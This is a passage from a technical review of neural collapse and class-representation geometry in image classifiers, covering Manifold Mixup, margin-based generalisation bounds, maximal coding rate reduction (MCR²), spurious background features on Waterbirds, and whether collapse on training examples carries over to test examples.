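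An appendix has stronger evidence, from MNIST networks with a narrow middle layer of 12 or 30 units, where all the mixing took place. In the 30-unit layer, the largest singular value hardly changed (14.68 at baseline and 14.43 with Manifold Mixup) while the smaller ones fell sharply, which a change of scale cannot explain. The corollary would still let each class vary in 21 of the 30 directions, so the flattening also seems to go further than the theory requires. Input mixup had no consistent effect on the smaller values. When Verma and colleagues moved the narrow layer to just after the first hidden layer, Manifold Mixup still flattened the classes, but less.

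Verma and colleagues also computed the spectrum of all ten digits together in the 12-unit layer, and found no clear difference between the baseline, input mixup and Manifold Mixup. The flattening therefore removes directions of variation within each digit without reducing the spread of the digits as a whole. They infer that the lost directions are those that point towards other classes, which fits the argument about conflicting labels.

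### Better accuracy, but from what?

The accuracy gains are clear. The table gives test errors for residual networks in per cent, with standard deviations over five runs. In these networks, shortcuts carry activations past groups of layers called blocks.

| Network | Dataset | No mixup | Input mixup | Manifold Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 4.83 ± 0.066 | 3.82 ± 0.048 | 2.95 ± 0.046 |
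| PreActResNet34 | CIFAR-10 | 4.64 ± 0.072 | 2.88 ± 0.043 | 2.54 ± 0.047 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.99 ± 0.118 | 2.92 ± 0.088 | 2.55 ± 0.024 |
| PreActResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 24.01 ± 0.376 | 22.11 ± 0.424 | 20.34 ± 0.525 |
| PreActResNet34 | CIFAR-100 | 23.55 ± 0.399 | 20.53 ± 0.330 | 18.35 ± 0.360 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 21.72 ± 0.117 | 18.89 ± 0.111 | 18.04 ± 0.171 |

Manifold Mixup has the lowest error in every row, and most of the differences are several times the standard deviations. It also did better than dropout and Cutout, which hides part of each image, when Verma and colleagues tuned each method separately on a PreActResNet50. They report gains on images with unfamiliar deformations too.

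But input mixup alone achieves between 52% and 84% of the improvement in each row, and on MNIST it did not reliably flatten the class representations, so at least half of the benefit may have little to do with flattening. AdaMix, another method that blends only inputs, had an error of 20.97% on CIFAR-100 with PreActResNet18, about one standard deviation from Manifold Mixup's 20.34%. More mixing is not always better. On Tiny ImageNet, Manifold Mixup raised accuracy from 55.52% to 58.70% with $\alpha = 0.2$ but lowered it to 48.14% with $\alpha = 2$.

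Verma and colleagues also varied which layers were eligible for mixing in a PreActResNet18. Layer 0 is the input, and the other numbers refer to the block after which mixing takes place. These test accuracies come from longer runs than those above and are reported without standard deviations.

| Eligible layers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.27 | 76.40 |
| {0} | 96.73 | 78.15 |
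| {1} | 96.10 | 78.72 |
| {2} | 95.19 | 76.50 |
| {2, 3} | 95.32 | 76.46 |
| {1, 2} | 96.35 | 78.69 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 96.51 | 79.31 |
| {0, 1} | 96.94 | 78.93 |
| {0, 1, 2} | 97.23 | 79.60 |
| {0, 1, 2, 3} | 96.92 | 80.18 |

Mixing only after block 2 makes no difference on either dataset, even though the theory is about mixing at a single, fairly deep layer. Adding block 2 to {0, 1} does help, by 0.29 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.67 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, every set that includes the input beats every set that does not. The hidden layers matter more on CIFAR-100, where {1} beats input mixup by about half a point and {1, 2, 3} beats it by more than a point.

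If mixing at {2} flattened the classes there, then flattening at that layer was not enough to improve accuracy; otherwise, the result is no evidence against flattening. Singular values from these runs would show whether the classes were flattened, but Verma and colleagues report singular values for MNIST and accuracy for other datasets, so readers cannot compare the two for the same network. In their training curves, the loss was lowest when mixing took place at the deepest layer, so those blends were apparently easy for the network to label. Flattening may be what makes them easy, in which case a flatter class would be a sign that the regulariser has become less effective.

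One ablation supports Verma and colleagues' view. They blocked updates from passing back through the mixing layer, so the earlier layers could no longer adapt to the blends. The error on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet18 was then 4.33%, compared with 2.95% for full Manifold Mixup and 4.83% for the baseline. Most of the benefit therefore depends on changes in the earlier layers, the ones that would have to do the flattening. However, blocking the updates also gives these layers less training, which could account for some of the increase in error.

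Blending could help for reasons other than flattening. In a synthetic task, Verma and colleagues trained networks on images whose label depended on an angle. The training angles ran from −70° to −50° for one class and from 50° to 80° for the other, and the test angles lay in the gap between them. Accuracy was 1.6% with no mixing and 0% with input mixup. It rose to 94.77% when they blended the angles themselves and drew new images at the blended angles. This mixing had no learned representation to flatten, and it helped because it filled the gap with sensible training examples.

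*How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (2020) instead explains mixup as approximately ordinary training with an added penalty. Its generalisation bound for Manifold Mixup covers networks that satisfy $\theta_1^{\top} \Sigma \theta_1 \leq \gamma$, where $\theta_1$ is a set of weights and $\Sigma$ is a matrix computed from the data. Shrinking the weights is enough to satisfy this condition, so the bound does not require any class's representation to vary in fewer directions.

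The contrast between the two kinds of mixup may also be less sharp than it appears from the MNIST spectra. Fisher and colleagues followed blended images through the layers of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They concluded that input mixup encourages behaviour like Manifold Mixup's in the layers before the last. They found the characteristic last-layer geometry across three datasets and two architectures, but it did not guarantee better accuracy. The change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.89 points for a wide residual network on FashionMNIST (a set of clothing images) to a gain of 9.88 points for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100.

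### Accuracy gains late in training

Papyan and colleagues report that in ordinary training, without blending, networks tend to generalise better as neural collapse progresses. They hypothesise that the benefits of fitting the training data completely are directly related to the collapse.

Their main evidence compares test accuracy at the start of the terminal phase with test accuracy at the last epoch (pass through the training data), for three architectures on seven datasets. Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 cases. Across all 21, the median change was 0.35 percentage points and the mean was 0.50. The largest gain was from 67.79% to 70.81%, for a DenseNet on STL10, a small image dataset. Accuracy fell for a DenseNet on CIFAR-100 (77.19% to 76.56%) and for two of the three networks on ImageNet, the largest dataset, including a DenseNet that dropped from 65.04% to 62.38%.

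The design probably exaggerates these gains. For each combination of dataset and architecture, Papyan and colleagues tried 25 learning rates (10 for ImageNet) and kept the network with the lowest test error at the last epoch, which favours runs that happened to finish well. They also cut the learning rate tenfold twice during training, and any cut made during the terminal phase could have raised accuracy by itself. Above all, they had no comparison group of networks that trained for just as long without collapsing. The table is good evidence that training past zero error usually does no harm on these datasets, but it doesn't show that collapse caused the gains.

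Papyan and colleagues also offer a reason why collapse might help. Suppose each representation is its class mean plus random noise, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and no mean is longer than 1. They prove that the symmetrical arrangement of neural collapse then makes errors as rare as possible when $\sigma$ is small. In this arrangement, the squared distance between any two of the $C$ means is $2C/(C-1)$. An error occurs when the noise carries a point more than halfway to another mean, and the probability of this is roughly

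$$\exp\left(-\frac{C}{4(C-1)\,\sigma^2}\right).$$

Halving $\sigma$, the scatter of new examples around their class means, multiplies the exponent by four, so misclassification would be much less likely. But collapse on the training examples need not reduce this scatter.

### Wider margins

The margin of a training example is the score of its correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges* that growing margins explain the late gains in accuracy. If an example has margin $p$ and there are $C$ classes, its cross-entropy loss lies between $\ln(1 + e^{-p})$ and $\ln(1 + (C-1)e^{-p})$. With ten classes, the loss is between 0.007 and 0.059 at a margin of 5, and below 0.0005 at a margin of 10. Pushing the loss towards zero therefore widens even the smallest margin without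 limit, long after the network has labelled every training example correctly. Gao and colleagues observed this growth in three architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In their account, training pushes the examples nearest to a decision boundary back towards their class centre, a process that ends in collapse.

They connect margins to test error with a bound that holds with high probability. Leaving out a term that depends on the chosen probability, it is

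$$\text{error} \;\lesssim\; \sum_{y} p(y) \sum_{y' \neq y} \left( \frac{\mathfrak{R}_{N_y}(\mathcal{F})}{\gamma_{y,y'}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln \log_2 (4K/\gamma_{y,y'})}{N_y}} \right) + L_{0,1}.$$

Here $p(y)$ is the share of class $y$ in the data, $N_y$ is its number of training examples, and $\gamma_{y,y'}$ is the margin that separates classes $y$ and $y'$ on the training set. $\mathfrak{R}$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions $\mathcal{F}$ can fit random labels, and $K$ is the largest margin any function in $\mathcal{F}$ can produce. $L_{0,1}$ counts training examples that fall short of the margin and is zero in the terminal phase. As the margins $\gamma$ grow, both terms in the brackets shrink, which lowers the bound.

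However, the bound is too loose to explain accuracy on these datasets. Since $K$ is at least as large as $\gamma$, the square root is at least $\sqrt{\ln 2 / N_y}$, and the bound adds one such term for each of the other classes. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so the total is at least $99 \times 0.037$, or about 3.7, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. For CIFAR-10, the bound is at least about 11%, however wide the margins are.

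Another problem is that doubling the final weights doubles every margin without changing any prediction. A growing margin can therefore indicate better generalisation only if it also grows relative to the size of the weights and representations.

Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, prove a more direct link, though for a simpler network. It has three layers, the first of them infinitely wide, and it trains on squared error with regularisation. Near any point where both the loss and its gradient are small, the representation of example $i$ is approximately

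$$h_i \approx c\, W (W^{\top} W)^{-1} y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is the example's label, $W$ contains the final weights and $c$ is a constant. Two examples with the same label therefore have almost the same representation, which is NC1. For certain well-separated data, Wu and Mondelli show that training achieves both this collapse and a test error that approaches zero. They describe the result as co-occurrence. Low training loss produces the collapse, and the separation of the data makes good generalisation possible, so the proof does not need collapse to improve accuracy.

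### The same collapse with different accuracy

If collapse determined generalisation, equally collapsed networks should do equally well on new images. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon*, tested this by fixing the final weights in advance. They computed an arrangement that put the classes as far apart as possible, then made ten versions by rotating it or swapping the classes' positions. They trained the same network once with each version, using the same random seed. Because the final weights stayed fixed, the representations had to line up with them.

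All the networks reached essentially perfect training accuracy and almost zero loss, but their test accuracies differed. The gap between the best and worst of ten positionings was 0.49 to 0.71 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 to 1.38 on CIFAR-100, depending on the architecture. For rotations, the gap was 0.63 to 1.73 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.16 to 1.59 on CIFAR-100. These gaps are larger than the median gain of 0.35 points that Papyan and colleagues found over the whole terminal phase.

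Some of the variation may be noise. Gao and colleagues did not report how much accuracy varies between seeds with the same arrangement. On CIFAR-100, the standard deviations across their ten versions were 0.23 to 0.52 points, close to the 0.11 to 0.53 that Verma and colleagues found across repeated runs of a single method. On CIFAR-10, they were 0.16 to 0.54 points, compared with 0.02 to 0.12 for Verma and colleagues. The arrangement may therefore matter more on CIFAR-10, although the two studies used different networks and training.

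Gao and colleagues suggest that position matters because a network learns more easily when similar classes are neighbours. The layers in this experiment had fewer units than there were classes (6 units for CIFAR-10 and 64 for CIFAR-100), so the classes could not all be equally far apart. Some versions could put cats next to dogs, and others could put them next to trucks. Their follow-up study also used layers of 32 and 256 units, wide enough for a fully symmetrical arrangement, and test accuracy still varied. Swapping classes should make no difference when all of them are equally far apart, but Gao and colleagues measured large differences between the margins of different class pairs even late in training.

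The effect of rotation is harder to explain, because rotation leaves every distance and angle between the classes unchanged. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that margins cannot explain it, and suspect that the cause is how training shapes the earlier layers.

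## The view that each class should fill a small subspace

Yi Ma, a computer scientist at the University of Hong Kong, and his collaborators agree that a network should compress each class, but they think ordinary training compresses it too much. Ma co-wrote both the paper by Yu and colleagues and the textbook by Buchanan and colleagues.

Training with cross-entropy tends to produce neural collapse, in which each class's representations shrink to roughly one point. Buchanan and colleagues call such an encoding "too lossy". It keeps the label but drops most of what one would need to segment, complete or generate an image. They want the representation of an apple to keep its shape and leaves as well as its colour, even if colour alone might distinguish it from an orange. If the representations of apples fill a subspace, a decoder could turn different points in it into images of different apples.

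They therefore want the members of a class to share a low-dimensional subspace, and the subspaces of different classes to be as unrelated as possible. Each subspace should also have as many dimensions as it can without overlapping the others. These aims conflict, so the group balanced them in a single score based on the number of bits needed to store the representations.

### Counting the bits

Suppose we want to store $N$ vectors of $d$ numbers each, with an error of at most $\epsilon$ per vector. We can cover the region containing the vectors with balls of radius $\epsilon$, number the balls, and store only the number of a ball that contains each vector. With $n$ balls, each vector takes $\log_2 n$ bits.

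To estimate $n$, Buchanan and colleagues treat the vectors as a Gaussian cloud centred on the origin. Let $Z$ be the matrix with one vector per column, so that the cloud's covariance is $ZZ^{\top}/N$. Storage error adds noise with variance $\epsilon^2/d$ in every direction. The volume of a cloud is proportional to the square root of the determinant of its covariance, and dividing the volume of the noisy cloud by the volume of the noise gives the number of balls:

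$$n \approx \frac{\sqrt{\det\left(\frac{\epsilon^2}{d} I + \frac{1}{N} ZZ^{\top}\right)}}{\sqrt{\det\left(\frac{\epsilon^2}{d} I\right)}} = \sqrt{\det\left(I + \frac{d}{N\epsilon^2} ZZ^{\top}\right)}.$$

The logarithm of this number is the coding rate:

$$R(Z) = \frac{1}{2} \log\det\left(I + \frac{d}{N\epsilon^2} ZZ^{\top}\right) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log\left(1 + \frac{d\,\sigma_i^2}{N\epsilon^2}\right).$$

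The second form uses the singular values of $Z$, without subtracting any mean. A direction in which the vectors extend much less than the precision adds almost nothing to the coding rate. The rate is therefore a soft count of directions, like effective rank, but it also depends on scale.

For example, take vectors of length one in two dimensions with $\epsilon = 0.5$, so that $d/\epsilon^2 = 8$. If they all lie on one line, the rate is $\frac{1}{2}\ln 9 = 1.10$. If they divide evenly between two perpendicular lines, it is $\ln 5 = 1.61$. (These figures use natural logarithms, whose unit is about 1.44 bits.)

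### The whole minus its parts

The training objective is maximal coding rate reduction, or MCR². If $Z_k$ holds the $N_k$ vectors of class $k$, the quantity to maximise is

$$\Delta R = R(Z) - \sum_k \frac{N_k}{N} R(Z_k).$$

The first term is the number of bits per vector needed to store all the classes with one shared set of balls. It grows as the representations spread out. The second is the average number of bits per vector when each class has its own set of balls, and it falls as the classes become thinner. The difference is how many bits per vector knowing the class saves, and it is never negative.

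Both terms are needed, because minimising the second alone could put every class on the same line, and maximising the first alone would scatter the vectors without regard to class. In the example above, if two equally large classes lie on perpendicular lines, $\Delta R$ is $1.61 - 1.10 = 0.51$. If they share a line, both terms are 1.10 and $\Delta R$ is zero.

The vectors' scale has to be fixed, because doubling every vector would raise the score from 0.51 to 1.08 without changing any shape. Yu and colleagues either set every vector's length to one or make the squared lengths in each class add up to the number of examples in that class.

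Since the objective does not subtract class means, a class shrunk to a single point still occupies one direction and has a coding rate of 1.10 in the example. The objective also treats a vector and its negative as the same direction, so two classes at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have a $\Delta R$ of zero even though they would be easy to separate.

### Why the best subspaces are at right angles

The cost of storing a class depends only on its singular values, so rotating the whole class leaves the second term of $\Delta R$ unchanged. It can change only the first term. Yu and colleagues prove that

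$$\det\left(I + \alpha ZZ^{\top}\right) \leq \prod_k \det\left(I + \alpha Z_k Z_k^{\top}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{d}{N\epsilon^2},$$

with equality only when every vector of one class is perpendicular to every vector of the others. Any other arrangement can therefore be improved by rotating the classes, as long as the space has enough dimensions for all of them. For two classes on lines at an angle $\theta$ in the example, the determinant is $9 + 16\sin^2\theta$. The score is 0 at 0 degrees, 0.42 at 60 degrees and 0.51 at 90 degrees.

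The number of directions each class should use depends on the precision. The table gives $\Delta R$ for two equally large, perpendicular classes in four dimensions.

| Precision | Each class on a line | Each class in a plane |
|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon = 0.5$ | 0.781 | 1.022 |
| $\epsilon = 1$ | 0.294 | 0.288 |

Planes score higher at the finer precision, but lines score slightly higher at the coarser one, because a plane splits the variance between two directions and leaves too little in each relative to $\epsilon$.

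In the theorem of Yu and colleagues, class $k$ may use at most $d_k$ dimensions. They conclude that the class will use all of them, with equal singular values except perhaps the smallest, whenever $\epsilon^4 < \min_k \frac{N_k}{N}\frac{d^2}{d_k^2}$. This condition is too loose. For the planes in the table the right-hand side is 2, so $\epsilon = 1$ satisfies it, but lines still score better than planes. Buchanan and colleagues multiply the right-hand side by an unspecified constant, which allows a stricter limit.

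The theorem takes $d_k$ as given. Ideally $d_k would match the number of ways in which members of the class differ, but $\Delta R$ does not measure this. When the precision is fine enough, $\Delta R$ is higher if the classes' subspaces together fill the whole layer. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, ten classes shared a 128-dimensional output, and each ended up with around a dozen dimensions. That is close to 128/10, so the number may reflect the width of the layer more than the variety of the images.

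Training may also stop before the classes reach their full dimension. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Local Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction via Error Bounds*, study a version of the objective that penalises large representations instead of fixing their scale. At every local maximum, the classes are perpendicular and the nonzero singular values within each class are equal, but a class can have any number of directions that fits in the space, including zero. Gradient ascent from a random start almost surely converges to one of these maxima, and Wang and colleagues prove that it converges quickly once it is close. The theory is therefore better evidence that classes become perpendicular than that each class stays varied. It also assumes that the representations can move freely, whereas a real network can produce only some arrangements of them.

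### Accuracy with clean and corrupted labels

Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with this objective alone and no final layer to produce class scores. They described each class by the mean and first 30 principal directions of its representations, then assigned each new image to the class whose subspace was nearest.

The network trained with MCR² on correct labels reached 92.20% accuracy. A similar network in Verma and colleagues' study reached 95.17% with ordinary training and no mixup. The two studies trained their networks differently, but these results don't suggest that MCR² improves ordinary test accuracy.

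The result also depended on the batch size, the number of images used in each training step. Accuracy was 82.33% with batches of 500 and 92.20% with batches of 1,000. In the same paper, Yu and colleagues report a simulation that may explain the difference. They randomly assigned 1,000 random vectors in 512 dimensions to ten classes. These vectors had a $\Delta R$ of 360, higher than the 338 for ten perpendicular classes with 30 dimensions each. With only about 100 vectors per class in such a large space, even random classes barely overlap, so a high score on a small batch need not mean that the network has learned anything about the classes. In 128 dimensions, the random vectors scored 39, compared with 117 for perpendicular classes with 12 dimensions each.

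The main evidence for the method comes from experiments in which Yu and colleagues randomly corrupted between 10% and 50% of the training labels and compared the method's test accuracy with that of cross-entropy.

| Corrupted labels | Cross-entropy | MCR² | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.91% | 91.16% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 86.12% | 89.70% | 3.58 |
| 30% | 79.15% | 88.18% | 9.03 |
| 40% | 72.45% | 86.66% | 14.21 |
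| 50% | 60.37% | 84.30% | 23.93 |

MCR² has a large advantage at high label noise, and the advantage hardly changed when Yu and colleagues varied the precision or the number of principal directions. They suggest that MCR² relies less on the labels because it also preserves structure in the images, but they leave the reason for its robustness open.

The comparison is not tightly controlled. The paper describes the training parameters as exactly the same, but its appendix lists a learning rate of 0.01 for MCR² and 0.1 for cross-entropy, as well as different numbers of epochs. The cross-entropy network trained for 400 epochs, which may have been long enough for it to memorise the wrong labels, so stopping earlier might have narrowed the gap. The table also has no standard deviations.

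The experiment also does not show that variety within classes caused the robustness, since MCR² changes the loss and the output layer too. A better test would keep the classes perpendicular but reduce each to one dimension. An older loss called OLE tends to do this, because its score is highest whenever the classes are perpendicular, whatever their dimension. Yu and colleagues compare the dimensions of the representations from OLE and MCR², but not the two methods' accuracy under label noise.

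They do show that the extra directions carry visible information. For birds and ships, they picked the images closest to each principal direction. Images picked for the same direction shared shapes, textures or styles, and looked quite different from those picked for other directions. With cross-entropy, the representations of all ten classes together had only slightly more than ten dimensions.

### Networks built from the objective

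The coding rate can also determine a network's layers. The gradient of $R(Z)$ is $\alpha(I + \alpha ZZ^{\top})^{-1}Z$. A step along it stretches the representations, proportionally more in directions where they have little variance. The second term of $\Delta R$ has a similar gradient for each class, and subtracting it shrinks that class's representations in directions where they have little variance. Each layer of the network ReduNet performs one step of gradient ascent on $\Delta R$.

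CRATE applies the idea to transformers, with a slightly different objective that also favours sparse representations, which have few nonzero numbers. Its attention layers compress the representations, and the layers that follow make them sparse. Wang and colleagues list two variants from 2025, one built only from attention and one whose running time grows linearly with the length of the input.

*Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) reports that CRATE, at its "Base" size, reaches 89.18% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 63.56% on CIFAR-100. The paper's attention-only network has about 31% fewer parameters and reaches 88.88% and 63.54%. Verma and colleagues' baseline, a convolutional network, reached 95.17% and 75.99%. Transformers usually need more training images than convolutional networks, so the coding rate may not be the cause of the difference.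 These figures show that one can derive a working classifier from the coding rate, but not that it generalises better.

### Birds on the wrong background

A class can fill a small subspace for the wrong reason. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Waterbirds, a set of bird images with land or water backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land.

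Researchers trained a ResNet18 with MCR², froze it, and fitted a linear classifier to its representations of the training images. They then tested the classifier on images of birds with the opposite background.

| Test group | Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds over water | 2,255 | 57.07% |
| Waterbirds over land | 642 | 10.90% |
| Both | 2,897 | 46.84% |

Random guessing would get 50%, so the network did badly. But a network that used only the background would get all of these images wrong, and this one labelled more than half of the landbirds correctly, so the background was not the only influence.

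Zhou and colleagues give no accuracy for birds on their usual background, so we can't tell how much of the failure comes from the background and how much from a network that recognises waterbirds poorly anywhere. Poor training is plausible because they used batches of only 128 images with a 128-dimensional output. Yu and colleagues had already lost ten points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same dimension with batches of 500. Maps of which pixels affect the representation do suggest that the network relies on the background, but the paper shows these maps for only one image per class.

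### A high score from the wrong feature

The paper's theoretical argument does not depend on how well that network was trained. Zhou and colleagues consider two equally common classes and inputs with two features, which can be thought of as the bird and its background. The bird always matches the label, while the background differs from it at some mismatch rate $\delta$. One encoder uses only the bird and outputs (1, 0) for a landbird and (0, 1) for a waterbird. The other uses only the background and outputs (1, 0) for land and (0, 1) for water.

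Take $d/\epsilon^2 = 8$, as before, and a mismatch rate of 1%. The bird encoder puts the classes on perpendicular lines and scores $\ln 5 - \frac{1}{2}\ln 9 = 0.511$, the highest possible value. With the background encoder, 99% of each class lies on one line and 1% on the other, so storing a class costs slightly more:

$$\Delta R = \ln 5 - \frac{1}{2}\ln\big[(1 + 8 \times 0.99)(1 + 8 \times 0.01)\big] = 0.477.$$

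This is only 7% below the optimum, and a classifier fitted to the background encoder is right 99% of the time. If the mismatch rate rises to 99%, most landbirds are over water and most waterbirds over land, so the same classifier is wrong 99% of the time. The score is still 0.477 because the two classes have swapped lines. The gap between the two encoders' scores shrinks as mismatches in training become rarer, to 0.004 at a rate of 0.1% and to zero when there are none.

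### Why invariance does not repair it

A common remedy for such shifts is to train on data from several environments, such as photographs from different places, and look for something that stays the same across them. Invariant risk minimisation requires a single classifier to be the best possible in every environment. Zhou and colleagues adapt this to the coding rate by requiring a single linear transformation of the representation to maximise $\Delta R$ in every training environment.

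The background encoder meets this requirement. If a transformation places its two output vectors at an angle $\theta$ while keeping their lengths at one, the score in an environment with mismatch rate $\delta$ is

$$\Delta R = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{9 + 16\sin^2\theta}{9 + 64\,\delta(1-\delta)\sin^2\theta}.$$

Unless $\delta$ is exactly one half, this is highest at 90 degrees, where the vectors already are. Leaving the representation unchanged is therefore optimal in every environment, including the reversed one, since $\delta(1-\delta)$ is the same for 1% and 99%. The coding rate depends on how well the classes separate, but not on which class lies in which direction, so this form of invariance does not ensure that each direction keeps the same label across environments.

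Invariant risk minimisation itself can be stricter. If the mismatch rates in two environments are 1% and 2%, the best predictions from the background are 99% certain in the first and 98% in the second, so no single set of probabilities is optimal in both. Zhou and colleagues point out this difference themselves.

### The limits of the objection

The objection concerns shifted inputs. If test images have the same 1% mismatch rate as the training images, the background encoder is 99% accurate, so the model gives no evidence that MCR² harms ordinary test accuracy.

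It is also not evidence that cross-entropy would do better. In the same model, the lowest cross-entropy loss is 0 using the bird and about 0.056 using the background, so cross-entropy also favours the bird by a margin that shrinks to zero as mismatches become rarer. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that many learning methods have trouble with unreliable cues, and did not train a cross-entropy network on Waterbirds.

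The failure also depends on the encoder falling short of the highest possible score. Zhou and colleagues prove that when every combination of bird and background occurs in training, any encoder with that score allows perfect classification after the shift. They leave open whether gradient training finds such an encoder or one that relies on the background.

We also cannot use the model to test the variety within classes that Ma's group values, because two perpendicular classes in two dimensions have only one direction each. A wider representation would have room for both the bird and the background. The Waterbirds network had 128 dimensions and still mislabelled most waterbirds over land, but we can't tell whether the extra dimensions helped without a cross-entropy network to compare it with.

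## The view that collapse reflects fitting the training set

Verma's group and Ma's group disagree about how much to compress each class's representation, but both expect the representation's shape to affect performance on new inputs. Hui and colleagues instead attribute neural collapse mainly to optimisation, the process that drives the training loss towards zero. They note that most experiments and theorems about collapse concern only the training examples.

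### Train collapse and test collapse

Their definitions distinguish the number of training examples, $n$, from the number of training steps, $t$. Let $h^t(x)$ be the penultimate-layer representation of input $x$ after $t$ steps, and let $k$ be the number of classes.

- Train collapse: there are $k$ distinct points, one per class, and every training example's representation approaches its own class's point as $t \to \infty$.
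- Weak test collapse: for every $n$, each new input also approaches one of $k$ points as $t \to \infty$, though it may be the wrong one.
- Strong test collapse: for every $n$, each new input approaches the point of its most probable class.

A Bayes-optimal classifier always picks the most probable class, and no classifier can make fewer errors. Under strong test collapse, one could read any input's Bayes-optimal label from the position of its representation. The definition covers every training set size $n$, so this would have to be possible even after training on ten examples. Ten random CIFAR-10 images include all ten classes only about once in 2,800 draws, so the network would nearly always have to recognise classes missing from its training set. Hui and colleagues therefore rule out strong test collapse in practice.

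Weak test collapse is possible. They describe how to produce it by training an ordinary network, then adding layers that replace each representation with a code for the network's decision, such as (1, 0, 0) for cat and (0, 1, 0) for dog. The extended network maps every new image to one of $k$ points. But they think ordinary training is unlikely to do this, because it would have to map a continuous range of images to a few isolated points.

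### Collapse without accuracy, and accuracy without collapse

Hui and colleagues use similar constructions to argue that train collapse is neither sufficient nor necessary for good generalisation. A network could place every training image on its class's point and send each new image to the point of a randomly chosen class. It would have complete train collapse and weak test collapse, but its accuracy on new images would be no better than chance. An accurate network could also have a penultimate unit that records the image's brightness but has zero weight in the final layer. The unit would not affect the predictions, but it would keep the images of a class from gathering at one point.

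Ordinary training may never produce such networks, so these examples don't rule out a link between collapse and accuracy in practice. Networks trained for less than one full pass through their data are a more natural example. They have not fitted that data and will not show train collapse, but Hui and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such networks matched the test performance of networks that had fitted their training sets completely.

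Kothapalli describes the reverse case. ResNet18 networks trained with three different optimisation methods all collapsed on the training images but differed in test accuracy. Gao and colleagues' networks with rotated final weights behaved similarly. Collapse on the training images could still contribute to accuracy.

### What happens to the test images

Hui and colleagues trained residual networks, DenseNets and VGG networks on five image datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and STL-10. Each run lasted 80,000 steps of 128 images, or about 205 passes through CIFAR-10. By the end, the networks made no training errors and their training loss was below $10^{-5}$.

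They measured train collapse with their ratio of within-class to between-class variance. For strong test collapse, they computed the same ratio from the test images and the test class means. For weak test collapse, they used k-means to find $k$ centres among the test representations, then measured each representation's distance to the nearest centre.

The training ratio usually fell towards zero, though it remained noticeable in some runs on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10. The test ratio stayed well above the training ratio and did not become negligible in any setting. On CIFAR-10, the weak version was smaller than the strong one, partly because k-means chooses its centres to make the distances small, but it did not vanish either.

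The strong ratio could not have vanished in these experiments, because classification errors also raise it. Suppose a network maps every test image exactly to one of ten symmetrically arranged points, but 5% of the images go to a wrong point, spread evenly over the other classes. The weak ratio is then zero, but the strong ratio is about 0.12. The failure of weak test collapse is therefore more informative, because it shows that test images also land away from the points.

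A smaller experiment fits the idea that collapse comes from optimisation. In a network with three hidden layers trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the layer nearest the output collapsed first and most, and the earliest layer collapsed least. Hui and colleagues call this "cascading collapse" and suggest that once the last layer has settled, it causes the layer before it to collapse too. They describe the result as preliminary.

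### More data, less train collapse

Hui and colleagues also trained a ResNet18 on 12,500, 25,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, stopping each run when the training loss reached $10^{-6}$. As the training set grew, within-class variance fell on test images but rose on training images. A VGG11 trained on subsets of FashionMNIST showed the same pattern. The networks trained on the least data thus showed the most collapse on the training set, and they generalised worst.

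This result depends on when training stops. Hui and colleagues expect that if training continued forever, the training variance would reach zero for every dataset size, while the test variance would still be smaller for larger datasets. Train collapse would then no longer vary with dataset size, so its negative correlation with test collapse would disappear. The experiment shows that a researcher cannot use the degree of train collapse to rank networks trained on different amounts of data.

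If a network trained on more data collapses less and is more accurate, that doesn't show that collapse on the training set makes networks worse. More data improves accuracy for other reasons, and a network may take longer to collapse on a larger set. Papyan and colleagues kept the dataset fixed and usually saw collapse and accuracy increase together.

Hui and colleagues are equally cautious about the link between lower test variance and better accuracy. A network whose test representations scatter widely will make inconsistent decisions, so any improvement in test error almost has to come with lower test variance. Kothapalli points out a related pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy on test images under the nearest-class-mean rule levelled off at about 60%, with a normalised variance of about 1/2. Earlier in training, when its accuracy on the training images was also about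 60%, the variance on those images was also about 1/2. This suggests that test variance may be largely another measure of test accuracy rather than an explanation of it.

### Does train collapse carry over?

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) had already argued in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* that collapse on the training examples does extend to new examples of the same classes. They measure it for two classes at a time, with the class-distance normalised variance (CDNV):

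$$V = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_1 + \mathrm{Var}_2}{2\,\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2}.$$

In the earlier example, the cats around (4, 1, 1) have variance 1. The squared distance between their mean and the dogs' mean, (1, 4, 1), is 18. If the dogs also have variance 1, $V$ is 1/18, or about 0.06.

Galanti and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$V_{\text{new}} \leq (V_{\text{train}} + B)(1 + A)^2.$$

$A$ and $B$ depend on how much the mean representation and the mean squared length differ between the training examples and the whole class. Both are small when these differences are small and the class means are far apart. For typical networks with bounded weights, the differences shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples per class.

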